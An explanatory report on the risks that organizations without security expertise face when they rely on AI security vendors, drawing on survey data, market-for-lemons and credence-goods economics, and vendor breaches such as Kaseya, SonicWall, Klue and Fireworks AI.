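# Risks when organizations without security expertise rely on AI security vendors

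## What these organizations buy and what they hand over

A security-naive organization is one with nobody on staff able to judge whether its computer security works. A dental practice, a housing charity or a parish council can be very good at its own work and still have no way of knowing whether an intruder is reading its email. Most organizations like these buy some protection from outside, often from an AI security vendor. Such a vendor sells protection that uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) or a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to do part of the detecting, judging or responding.

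The vendor needs the customer's data, passwords and keys to do this work, and often permission to change the customer's systems. In practice, it also decides which events the customer hears about. The arrangement can fail because an attacker breaks into the vendor, harm comes through the vendor's software or suppliers, planted text misleads the AI, or the customer starts to feel safe without good reason.

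### The security poverty line

The problem is older than the AI products. Wendy Nather, a former head of security who had become an industry analyst, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011, according to SC Media's *Influencer*, a trade-press profile. An organization below the line cannot effectively protect itself. Nather had four shortages in mind, which Levy, in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, lists as money, expertise, capability and influence. Levy runs Sophos, which sells security services to organizations below the line, but his list matches Nather's own accounts.

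Expertise means knowing what to buy, how to set it up and how to run it. In a talk covered by TechSmart (2022), Nather set a slightly higher standard, describing expertise as the experience that lets someone respond to the unexpected. Capability is what an organization's constraints allow it to do. A hotel that won't let anything disturb its guests will refuse a control that adds a step to their login, even if it can afford the control and knows how to install it. Influence is the power to change what suppliers do. A 40-person firm can only ask a software company to add a security feature, while a multinational can threaten to end the contract if the company refuses.

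Extra money does not fix the other three. Levy gives the example of an organization with a budget but no expertise, which ends up with tools it doesn't use. Nather says that even large organizations with large budgets can fall below the line. In *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, Schneier quoted a passage that also puts companies with a couple of hundred to a couple of thousand employees there, because they are big enough to have data worth stealing but too small for a dedicated security staff.

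A security-naive organization is below the line on expertise, however much money it has, but an organization can be below the line without being naive. Nather told O'Donnell-Welch, in *Q&A*, that she once started a security job in state government with "a literal budget of zero, and no people". That office was surely below the line, but it was not naive, because Nather could tell what was missing.

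### How many organizations rely on a provider

The best recent figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025 and held 44 longer interviews. Among micro businesses (one to nine employees), 44% had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. The share was 64% among small businesses (10 to 49 employees) and 70% among medium ones, but only 42% among large ones, perhaps because large firms employ their own specialists. A quarter of charities had a provider.

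Few of these organizations have anyone who could check the provider's work. When Ipsos asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, small businesses most often put forward an office manager (26%), followed by another senior manager or the chief executive. Very few put forward someone in an IT role.

Only 15% of all businesses formally review the risks that their immediate suppliers pose, and 25% have a formal incident response plan, which sets out what to do when an attack happens. Among small businesses, 22% review their suppliers. Even if all of those firms have a security provider, at least 42% of small businesses have a provider but don't formally review any supplier.

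These figures count any external provider, whether or not its tools contain AI. The survey leaves out sole traders and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it doesn't cover local councils. But the interviews are consistent with the figures. Smaller businesses told the researchers that they go to their IT provider for advice as well as protection, and one chief executive said the provider "has the final say in control".

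Official figures from Canada and Ireland look similar. Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) found that half of firms with ten or more employees had cyber security employees in 2023, down from 61% in 2021. Among firms that had none, the most common reason, given by 47%, was that consultants or contractors did the monitoring. In Ireland, 51% of enterprises used outside suppliers both to run their IT and to secure it in 2022, according to the Central Statistics Office's *ICT Security*, though firms could choose more than one answer.

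Levy gives a starker figure: fewer than 35,000 of the world's roughly 359 million businesses, or about one in 10,000, employ a chief information security officer, the executive who runs security. But the figure comes from a company whose sales pitch depends on the gap being wide, and it misses the many firms that have a competent security person without that title, so the government surveys are a better guide.

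It is harder to say how much of this outsourced protection uses AI. Most organizations told the British interviewers that they did not use AI as a cyber defense. Some were probably mistaken, because DSIT found that 81% of businesses have up-to-date malware protection, and mainstream malware protection has used machine learning for years. One small firm wanted "the equivalent of an [Accountant qualification] for AI" before giving AI access to its spreadsheets, though an antivirus program that uses machine learning was quite possibly already scanning them.

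### What the products do

Endpoint protection is software that runs on each laptop, server or phone and monitors files and programs. A machine-learning model scores each new program by how closely it resembles known malicious software, and the product blocks programs that score above a certain level. Nobody approves the decision, because a person would be far too slow. Email filtering similarly scores each message's sender, links and wording, then delivers the message or holds it back. People usually get involved afterwards, such as when an employee reports that an expected invoice hasn't arrived.

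Vulnerability scanning looks for known weaknesses, such as a program that lacks last month's security update. It mainly compares software versions against a list of published flaws, which takes no AI. Vendors use machine learning mainly to rank the results by how likely attackers are to exploit them. The customer then decides what to fix, and organizations without security expertise get stuck at this step. Nather told O'Donnell-Welch that a scanner is not much help to an organization that cannot make changes. Some providers now handle the fixes too. A medium-sized construction company told DSIT's researchers that its provider had begun searching for vulnerabilities and fixing them.

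Compliance automation software produces evidence of a company's security for people outside the company. It connects to the company's cloud accounts, collects proof that certain controls are on, such as a second check at every employee's login, and may use a language model to draft policies or fill in customers' security questionnaires. The goal is often a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's report on a company's security controls. A human accountant signs the opinion, but the software assembles much of what the accountant reads. Vendors show SOC 2 reports to their customers, and small firms also feel pressure to show their clients that they are secure. An interviewee at a small professional firm said of its leaders that "they just want to tell clients we are secure".

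Managed detection and response is mainly a service, in which an outside provider watches a customer's computers and accounts, usually day and night, and acts on attacks. The provider's analysts work in a security operations center and traditionally read the alerts themselves. Vendors now have AI review the alerts first. In the more limited version, a model examines each alert, closes the ones it classes as harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. In the stronger version, the vendor runs a security agent, a language-model system that reads security data and can recommend or take actions, such as cutting an infected computer off from the network.

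Sophos is a current example of the stronger version. Levy describes detection and response that sorts alerts in seconds, and AI agents that "investigate, reason, and act inside well-defined boundaries" under the supervision of human analysts. He calls this "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the system acts while a person watches and can step in, whereas a system with a human in the loop waits for approval before it acts. Levy argues that a customer with no security chief needs a product that makes a security chief's decisions. This is a vendor's account of its own design, not evidence of how well the design works. In either arrangement, the supervisors work for the vendor, and the customer neither approves the system's actions nor monitors them.

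Nather argued at a security conference that a dashboard showing everything may be less useful to a part-time administrator, who just needs to find a problem and fix it, according to Jisc, the British education technology body. A security agent is appealing because the administrator doesn't have to look at all.

### One suspicious login

The example firm is an invented accountancy practice with 40 people and no security staff. It keeps its clients' tax records and bank details in a cloud service for email and documents. The office manager handles security, along with the lease and the printers. The firm pays a vendor for managed detection and response, which includes a security agent.

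Someone signs in to a tax partner's account on a January evening with the correct password. The cloud service records the sign-in in its log, including the time, the account, the visitor's internet address and a description of the visitor's browser. The visitor's own computer supplies the browser description, so if the visitor is an attacker, the attacker wrote that part of the log.

The line reaches the vendor soon afterwards, because on installation day the office manager clicked "accept" on a screen that gave the vendor access. A detection rule compares the line with earlier ones. The same account signed in from Leeds at five past six, and the new address is in São Paulo, more than 9,000 kilometers away. Nobody can travel that far in two hours, so the rule raises an alert, which is an event that a tool has marked as possibly hostile and that needs a judgment. The sign-in may still be harmless,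 because the partner may be at home in Leeds using a VPN, a service that routes a computer's traffic through another place.

Next the agent checks, as a human analyst would, whether the account has used that address before, whether the login passed the second check on the partner's phone, and what the account has done since. Suppose it finds a new mailbox rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address, which is a known way to prepare for payment fraud. It classes the login as hostile and writes a short explanation. If there were no such rule and the address belonged to a well-known VPN company, the agent would more likely class the login as harmless and close the alert.

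Once the agent judges the activity hostile, it ends the account's open sessions, blocks new sign-ins and removes the forwarding rule. Depending on the contract, one of the vendor's analysts approves these actions first or reviews them later. The office manager finds an email about the incident in the morning.

A mistake in either direction can have serious consequences. If the agent wrongly closes the alert, an intruder can read clients' tax files for weeks. If it blocks a partner who was only using a VPN on January 31, the UK deadline for online tax returns, the partner spends that evening on the phone to the vendor.

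### What the vendor holds

The vendor holds something different at each of the five steps from log to report, and the firm handed over most of it with one click.

| Step | What the vendor holds | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A running copy of the firm's sign-ins and account activity | See who works when, from where and on what |
| Alert | The detection rules | Decide which events get any attention |
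| AI judgment | Credentials that open mailboxes and settings | Read client correspondence as well as records about it |
| Response | Credentials that can change accounts and computers | Lock people out, delete messages, disconnect machines |
| Report to the firm | The only full account of what happened | Decide what the office manager hears |

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. A token is a long string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. Anyone with a copy of the vendor's token has the vendor's access, typically at any hour and without the phone check that the firm's own staff have to pass.

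The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Judging the São Paulo login requires permission to read sign-in records and mailbox rules, while only the response requires permission to disable accounts. Neither task requires permission to create new administrators. A specialist would grant the first two permissions separately and withhold the third. The office manager sees one list of technical permissions with a single approval button, and has no basis for rejecting any of them. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights to specific users. This is good practice, but a firm can truthfully report it even if its provider is one of those users.

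Many small firms buy through a managed service provider, a company that runs their IT. The provider picks the security product and holds the administrator account, so the firm may never have dealt with the AI security vendor whose software reads its email.

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because it looks like good service. The construction company in DSIT's interviews was pleased with this: "Our MSP will generally bring any issues to my attention first." Someone has to filter the logs, since an office manager would learn nothing from thousands of lines. But the example firm never sees the alerts that the agent closed. Its monthly report lists 3,120 events and no incidents. This is an all-clear, a statement that the period shows no sign of attack. The report would look the same if the agent had closed the São Paulo alert by mistake.

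## Why a buyer without experts cannot judge the product

The example firm's office manager can't tell a good product from a poor one before signing. The monthly reports don't help much afterwards, because in most months nothing visibly goes wrong with either. The vendor presumably knows more than the firm does, and it also writes the sales material. If so, a vendor can succeed without protecting its customers well, and neither price nor marketing is a good guide to quality.

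Most of this argument is sound. The weakest step is the claim that vendors know how good their own products are, but the conclusion mostly holds without it.

### Before signing

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. An owner finds out over months of driving whether the car is a lemon, but a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore have to sell for the same price, so the owners of good cars would rather keep them.

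Suppose that security products come in two kinds. A good one costs the vendor 70 to provide and is worth 100 to the customer, while a poor one costs 10 and is worth 20. Half of the products on sale are good. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

A good vendor can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market. Customers then realize that only poor products remain and offer at most 20. Each lost sale of a good product would have created a gain of 30 for the vendor and customer to share.

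If more than 62.5% of products were good, customers would pay over 70 and good vendors could stay. But at a price of 70 a good vendor only breaks even, while a poor one makes 60 on each sale, so vendors would have a strong reason to switch to poor products until the share of good ones fell again. In Akerlof's own, harsher example, no cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. At a price p (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2 and buyers will pay only three quarters of p.

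*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) used Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) gave the example of the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it, but the website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature and didn't encrypt the data. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival company's stick was any better.

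He also described the firewall market of the late 1980s and early 1990s, where more than a hundred products competed. The winners were easy to set up and didn't annoy users, but they weren't the most secure. This differs slightly from Akerlof's model, in which buyers see only the price. An office manager can see how long installation takes and whether the vendor answers the phone, and vendors compete hard on such things. But a vendor that spends money on catching more attacks has less to spend on anything the customer will notice.

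### After a quiet year

A car buyer eventually learns the car's quality, but a buyer of security may not. Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which the shopper can judge after drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it. An earlier paper by the same economists, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), uses a stricter definition, in which an expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Security fits both definitions, since the example firm knows neither how much protection it needs nor how much it is getting.

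Protection is especially hard to judge because success looks like nothing happening. Economics Online makes this point about security guards, whose "output" is the absence of loss, and it applies equally to software. Suppose that a good vendor leaves the firm with a 5% chance of a breach each year and a poor vendor leaves it with a 15% chance. The office manager starts with even odds on which kind the firm has hired. After one quiet year, the probability that the vendor is good is:

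(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

Five years without a breach raise the probability that the vendor is good from 50% to only about 64%. Reaching 95% would take 27 such years, and even a good vendor has only a one-in-four chance of going that long without a breach. A single breach is more informative because it cuts the probability from 50% to 25%. But by then the firm has lost its clients' tax records, and the vendor may still be a good one that was unlucky.

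Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the office manager hears about every breach, and the vendor is the one looking for them. If a good vendor finds every breach and a poor one finds only a third, the firm learns of a breach in 5% of years either way, so a year without a reported breach doesn't help it tell which kind of vendor it has. A poor vendor may not look hard, either. *Outsourcing Information Security*, a mathematical study of these contracts, showed that a provider has a significant disincentive to detect breaches when the same contract makes it responsible for preventing them. Presumably this is because every breach it finds is evidence against its own work.

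Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three ways for the seller of a credence good to exploit a customer. The example firm might get too little, such as monitoring that misses half its accounts, or too much, such as a product designed for a bank. Or it might pay for analysts to read its alerts overnight when only software does. Ding and Yurcik (2005) point out in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* that a security provider can raise its profits by putting in less effort than the contract requires, because customers can't observe that effort.

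There is good evidence that sellers in other markets give bad advice to buyers who cannot judge it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another study, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. The researchers could count the bad advice because they knew the right answer in advance, which nobody does for the example firm's network. These cases mostly involve selling too much, but selling too little is probably the bigger worry in security, because an untreated tooth eventually hurts, while an intruder who only reads email may never cause symptoms the firm can trace.

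Markets for credence goods sometimes work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices alone keep sellers honest under certain conditions. One condition is that customers can verify which service they received or that the seller is liable for providing too little. The example firm can't verify whether anyone read its alerts, so it would have to rely on liability.

### What vendors know

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that the vendor often doesn't know the quality of its product either. For example, the maker of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but can't easily check that it reduces burglaries, because real burglars don't take part in tests, and they look for whatever the tests missed. Grigg calls a product a silver bullet when neither the buyer nor the vendor has enough information to know whether it works.

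In a market like this, buyers need another basis for choosing, and Grigg thinks they choose to avoid blame. A company that suffers a breach while using the same products as its competitors can say it was unlucky, but if it had chosen something unusual, people would blame the choice. Companies therefore converge on the same products and call them best practice. A better product struggles to win customers because the first company to switch takes on extra risk of blame. Anderson similarly observed that managers often buy products they know are mediocre from big-name suppliers to minimize their chance of getting fired.

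| Model | Who knows the quality | When the buyer finds out | Why poor products survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | The seller | Soon after buying | Buyers offer an average price, which doesn't cover the cost of good products |
| Credence good | The seller | Perhaps never | Customers can't catch a seller who does too little or charges too much |
| Silver bullet | Nobody | Only if attacks are frequent | Buyers copy each other to avoid blame |

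Grigg admits he has only anecdotes for his claim that sellers are ignorant, and the claim seems too strong for managed detection and response. He says himself that frequent events turn ignorance into knowledge. Visa, his example, suffers millions of small breaches a year and survives comfortably, whereas the bank Barings looked secure until a single breach destroyed it. A vendor with a thousand customers is closer to Visa. On the numbers above, it would expect about 50 breaches a year among them if its service is good and about 150 if it is poor. It could therefore learn from one year of data whether its service is good or poor, which the office manager couldn't learn in a working lifetime.

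A vendor knows how many analysts work at night and how many alerts its AI closes without anyone reading them. But it counts only the breaches that someone discovers, and it may not know how its rivals are doing. So vendors probably know their own effort well and their results only roughly. Buyers could demand the staffing figures now, but finding out how many attacks the product misses would take new work.

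### What expert buyers report

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) suggests that the problem is not limited to small buyers, because large companies with security departments mostly can't judge these products either. For the report, the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people, about half of them chief information security officers from large companies and government. The rest included vendors, testers and regulators. Garrison Technology, itself a security vendor, paid for his time.

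Ninety percent of the interviewees said that security technology doesn't work as well as it needs to. One security chief said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". Another said that newer products typically arrive 60 to 70% complete, leaving the customer to finish them. When Hubback asked how their organizations evaluate whether a product works, nobody referred to a common definition, and many said they had never thought about it.

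The 90% figure is limited evidence because it measures opinion, and people who can't measure efficacy can't say how far products fall short. Hubback also suggested the economic explanation to the interviewees himself, after his open questions, so it isn't surprising that everyone who saw a problem agreed with it. The few who run tests provide more useful evidence. A security chief in aerospace and defense said of newer kinds of product that "we find many claims that can't be substantiated in our test lab".

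An older survey by the analyst firm Forrester also suggests that companies cannot tell how well their security works. Grigg's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites the survey, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Microsoft and RSA, which both sold security products, commissioned the research. Some companies surely face more attacks than others, so their ratings needn't match their incidents exactly, but one would expect some connection if the companies could tell what was working.

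Debate Security also reproduced figures showing that the six largest specialist security companies with public accounts spent 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016/17, compared with 17% at Microsoft. Such spending would make sense if vendors win customers by persuasion, but young software companies often spend heavily on sales whatever they sell, so the figures are only weak evidence about quality.

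### Can someone else judge for the buyer?

One objection is that the office manager doesn't need to judge the product. Most car buyers can't assess brakes either, and they are fairly safe because other people can. A mailing-list contributor quoted in *interesting paper on the economics of security* (Leichter, 2007) noted that security products aren't much like used cars, each of which is unique. Every copy of a program is the same, so in principle one competent test could inform every buyer.

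This is a good objection to the simplest version of the lemons argument, and it works for outright fakes. Tweakers.net only had to break one Secustick, and the product seems to have disappeared from sale. But as Schneier pointed out, a firewall is much harder to test than a memory stick, and the vendor has usually released a new version by the time the testers finish. He also found that many reviews compared whatever was easy to measure, such as how much traffic a firewall could handle.

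A managed service also varies more between customers than a program does. Two customers of the same vendor can have different accounts connected, different settings and different analysts on duty. A bank that tests the product learns how it performs with the bank's own specialists running it, but learns little about the version that the example firm gets. Most expert buyers don't test much anyway. Only about 20% of the security chiefs in Hubback's interviews mentioned penetration testing, in which a customer hires people to attack its systems, and only a couple spent significant amounts on it.

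Reputation protects buyers only if customers notice when a product fails. Akerlof listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand. But intrusions that nobody discovers don't hurt a security vendor's brand, even though a public scandal can damage it badly.

For many small firms, the expert is their managed service provider. The provider sees the same product at dozens of clients, so it can probably spot one that constantly breaks or raises absurd alerts, but it is less likely to compare how many attacks each product misses. Debate Security found that resellers and the firms that install security systems typically stick to industry-standard products, even when they have the skills to test others, because their customers are satisfied with those products. This is the same copying that Grigg describes among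 buyers.

A second opinion could help more. Ke, Hui and Yue, in *Information Security as a Credence Good*, modeled a security provider that knows each client's risk and can lie about it. With no outside check, the provider charges everyone the same price, and its advice about risk is worthless. If clients can cheaply pay a consultant for a second diagnosis, the provider becomes honest, even if clients told they are high-risk only sometimes do so. This does not hold when a breach at one client can harm others through the provider's network. The provider then charges everyone the high-risk price, and low-risk clients go without its service. Real providers connect many clients' systems, so the office manager may learn from a second opinion that the firm is overpaying but still not get a better offer.

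The market probably removes products that do nothing, and it rewards products that are pleasant to use. It does much less to separate a vendor that leaves a 5% chance of a breach from one that leaves 15%, which is the difference that matters most to the example firm.

### What AI adds

All of this was true of firewalls in the 1990s. AI products are harder to judge partly because they keep changing. The vendor can retrain its model or switch to another one at any time, and the customer may not hear about it. The change may well improve the product, but the customer's experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each January's update is equally likely to make the product good or poor, regardless of how good it was before. After five quiet years, the office manager could be only 53% confident that the current version is good, the same as after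 one quiet year.

Accuracy can also fall without an update, because customers change what they do and the model's baseline of normal activity goes out of date. VikingCloud's *AI-Enabled MDR* (2026), a guide for companies with many sites, advises buyers to ask how a vendor monitors accuracy over time and what it does when accuracy drifts. VikingCloud sells managed detection and response with human analysts, so it benefits when buyers distrust vendors that rely more on AI. The questions are still good, but an office manager who asks them cannot judge the answers.

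AI products also explain their decisions, but a buyer without experts can't verify the explanations. When the security agent closes the São Paulo alert, it might write that the address belongs to a VPN company the partner has used before. The note would be just as convincing if the partner had never used that company. VikingCloud acknowledges that language models sometimes invent correlations, misread timestamps or reach a "confident-sounding conclusion" that the data doesn't support, though it doesn't say how often. Written explanations do help buyers who have a specialist to check them against the log.

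Grigg drew on the economist Michael Spence's work on hiring. An employer can treat a degree as evidence of an applicant's ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. A clear account of an incident used to work in a similar way, because the writer generally had to understand the incident. A language model can write one in seconds, at almost no cost, whether or not it has classified the login correctly. The office manager could judge few things besides whether an explanation made sense, and a sensible explanation is now much weaker evidence that the vendor knows what it is doing.

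## When the vendor itself is breached

Even a good vendor can be breached. In a vendor compromise, an attacker gains control of a vendor's systems or accounts and through them reaches the data or access that customers gave the vendor. The attacker may only steal data the vendor holds, such as the example firm's sign-in records and copies of client emails the security agent has read. Worse, the attacker may use the vendor's control over customers' systems, for example to lock the firm's partners out of their accounts or to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

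Nobody can take back stolen data, so after a theft the firm can only warn its clients and watch for fraud. If an intruder is using the vendor's access, the firm can still stop the attack by removing that access in time. A theft can also give an intruder control of the firm's systems, because the stolen data may include passwords or tokens.

### Why attackers choose vendors

An attacker who breaks into the example firm gets one firm's tax records. A vendor with 1,000 customers of that size is probably harder to break into, but nowhere near 1,000 times harder. Skilled criminals who wouldn't spend a week on a 40-person accountancy practice might well spend months on its vendor.

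A security vendor also has privileges that an intruder normally has to work to get. Endpoint protection software must be able to read every file and stop any program, so it has almost complete control of the computer. Someone who steals an employee's password still has to get from that account to an administrator's, and may be detected in the process. An attacker who has breached the vendor can often skip this step.

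Customers also exempt the vendor's software from their other security products, which would otherwise block it because it behaves rather like malicious software, reading everything and reporting to a distant server. The rule that flagged the São Paulo login wouldn't help much here. The vendor's programs routinely sign in from distant data centers, so an attacker with the vendor's token looks much like the vendor, and any alert would go to the vendor.

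AI vendors also attract thieves because access to large models is expensive and easy to resell. Criminals who hijack a company's account with a model provider can run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to Google researchers quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). An AI security vendor that pays for such access could become a target for thieves who want only the access, but who might then find the accountants' data.

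### Kaseya: control of customers' computers

Kaseya sells software for managing computers remotely, mainly to managed service providers. It isn't primarily a security company, but its product VSA could run commands on every computer a provider looked after, which is the kind of access a security agent needs.

On July 2, 2021, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA servers that providers ran themselves, and used them to send a fake update to clients' computers. The update turned off parts of Microsoft's built-in antivirus and encrypted the computers' files. Kaseya had instructed providers to exempt VSA's working folder from antivirus scans during setup, and the attackers put their files in that folder.

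Kaseya said the attackers directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers but affected up to 1,500 businesses that relied on them. Using both upper figures, that averages about 25 affected businesses per compromised customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 stores because a supplier of its checkout systems used Kaseya's VSA software.

The attackers controlled IT providers' servers, so they didn't need to enter Kaseya's network. For a dental practice that had never heard of Kaseya, the vendor was its IT provider. Kaseya told providers that same day to switch off their servers, which protected many clients but came too late for computers the attackers had already encrypted.

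### SonicWall: a growing estimate

SonicWall is a security vendor that makes firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet. Many of its customers are small and medium-sized firms. It also stored backups of firewall settings in the cloud for customers who wanted them. In September 2025 it disclosed that attackers had obtained some of these backups.

According to the change log in its advisory, SonicWall said on September 17 that the breach affected fewer than 5% of firewalls. Five days later, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still referred to "a subset of customers" in *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025). On October 8, after an investigation with the incident-response company Mandiant, SonicWall said that the attackers had accessed the backups of every customer who had used its backup service.

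The first figure is a share of all firewalls and the last covers all users of one service, so it isn't clear how far off the first estimate was. But a customer who checked the list in September and didn't find its firewall there could easily have concluded that it was safe. On September 24, a week after the first announcement, SonicWall added a note telling customers to keep checking the list.

Each stolen file held a complete copy of a firewall's settings. SonicWall had encrypted the passwords in each file, using a strong modern method on newer models and an outdated one called 3DES on older ones. Anyone with the file could read the rest after a simple decoding step. SonicWall also encrypted each whole file in storage, but its download system removes that encryption before sending a file out, so it didn't help if the attackers used that system. CISA warned that the files contained information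 that could help attackers get into customers' firewalls. Daily Security Review's *SonicWall Confirms State-Sponsored Hackers Targeted Cloud Backup Service* reported that the investigation attributed the theft to a state-sponsored group.

SonicWall couldn't repair the damage by itself. It told customers they were "responsible for completing the required updates" and should review every service whose password had been in use at or before the time of the backup. If the example firm had such a firewall, somebody would have to change the passwords for remote access and administration without taking the office offline. The office manager would call the firm's IT provider, whose other clients might well need the same job done that week.

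### Klue: security companies' own customer lists

Klue sells AI software that helps sales teams track competitors. It has about 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack*. Klue doesn't sell security, but several security companies used its software and had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections used OAuth, a common standard for granting access by token.

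On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to get into Klue's GitHub account and added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on June 12, and Klue replaced the tokens that morning. The security company CrowdStrike investigated but never established how the attacker got the GitHub token. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in the attack, believes the attacker got in with a credential Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never switched off.

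The attacker needed only about a day. More than a dozen organizations confirmed that the attack affected them, according to *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the US financial regulator FINRA. They included the password manager LastPass and the security companies BeyondTrust, Tanium and HackerOne.

Among the victims, Huntress is probably the most like the example firm's vendor, because it sells managed detection and response, largely to smaller businesses. The attacker stole customers' names, work emails and phone numbers, along with records of the products they used, the prices they paid and Huntress salespeople's notes. Huntress said the attacker got no passwords and none of the security data it collects from customers' computers. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* similarly describes a theft of sales records that didn't affect its products. Both companies have an interest in saying this,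 but the criminals published Huntress's files on June 22, so other people could have noticed if Huntress's account was false.

Even a stolen sales record could help a criminal attack the example firm, because it shows who handles security, which product the firm bought and roughly what it pays. With those details, the criminal could write a convincing email saying that the firm's protection has lapsed and that the office manager must sign in to reconnect it. Huntress warned that criminals might pose as its employees in this way. The office manager is the only person at the firm who approves such requests, and lacks the expertise to spot a technical mistake in the email.

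When Klue first alerted customers, on June 13, it didn't say which of them the attack had affected. Three days later, the criminals emailed Huntress staff, saying they had downloaded Huntress's data.

### Fireworks AI: credentials that raised no alarm

Fireworks AI, an AI vendor rather than a security vendor, runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, Greig reported. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials.

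The next day, attackers used credentials stolen from a service provider to access data belonging to Uber, according to a timeline based on company statements in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The provider told Uber about the breach on October 9. The attackers had accessed names, addresses, dates of birth and images of driver's licenses. *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026) cites a Texas filing that listed 149,346 people affected.

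Uber has a team that monitors its cloud systems, including the storage that held the data. The team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials", according to a statement quoted by Delgado (2026) in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*. An intruder with valid credentials can still be detected, because a system can also raise an alert when a known account signs in from a new place or downloads an unusual amount, as Delgado points out. But if Uber's specialists missed the intruder, the example firm has little chance of noticing a similar intrusion.

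It is not certain that the provider was Fireworks. Delgado wrote on November 17 that Uber hadn't confirmed it, while Abdullahi (2026), in *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach*, reported the same day that Uber had. If the provider was Fireworks, the attackers opened Uber's data a day after Fireworks found the misuse and two days before Uber heard about it, so even a perfect procedure for cutting off the vendor would have started too late.

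Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, but on November 9 it said the attackers had reached datasets in a limited number of accounts. It also disclosed a second intrusion, on October 24, through a cloud company that hosted its research machines.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had a similar experience. On November 2, Fireworks told it that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Notion disconnected Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there a day later, but this couldn't remove what the attackers had already copied. On November 6, Notion learned that the attackers might also have customers' data, which turned out to include transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI.

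A customer should therefore treat a vendor's first statement about a breach as a minimum estimate of its extent. First statements are sometimes accurate. Huntress's early description of what it had lost, for example, matched the files the criminals later published. But a firm that isn't on the first list of victims should keep checking for at least a month.

In a related case, the AI coding company Cursor said that a key it had given Fireworks gave access to stored records from its coding agents. David writes that attackers found credentials in those records and that a tampered programming tool then reached users through Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. In another case, according to the security vendor Trend Micro, attackers who compromised the AI vendor Context.ai used its access to enter the internal systems of the web hosting company Vercel.

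In none of these cases did an attacker take over an AI security vendor's agent and turn it on small customers. That risk is an inference from cases that each contain part of it. Kaseya had power over customers' computers, SonicWall and Huntress had small customers, and Klue and Fireworks were AI companies. The inference seems fairly safe, because a security agent that can disable accounts needs credentials that allow it to, and an attacker can steal those like any others.

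### One breach, a thousand firms

Suppose that 1,000 firms like the example firm each have a 5% chance of a breach every year when they look after themselves. They all hire the same vendor, which reduces this to 2%. But there is also a 1% chance each year that someone breaks into the vendor and reaches every customer. Each firm's total risk is now:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

| | No vendor | One shared vendor | Shared vendor with ten separate groups |
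|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly risk | 5% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Average number of firms breached per year | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| Firms breached in an ordinary year | About 50 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Firms breached in a year when an attacker gets into the vendor | None through a vendor | 1,000 | About 120 |

The shared vendor benefits each firm and reduces the average number of breaches, but it also creates a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 firms are breached together, or about 10% over a decade. Without the vendor, the chance of even 100 breaches in one year would be less than one in a billion if the firms' breaches were independent. Real breaches aren't independent, because small firms tend to use the same software and one flaw can expose many of them, so the actual difference is smaller.

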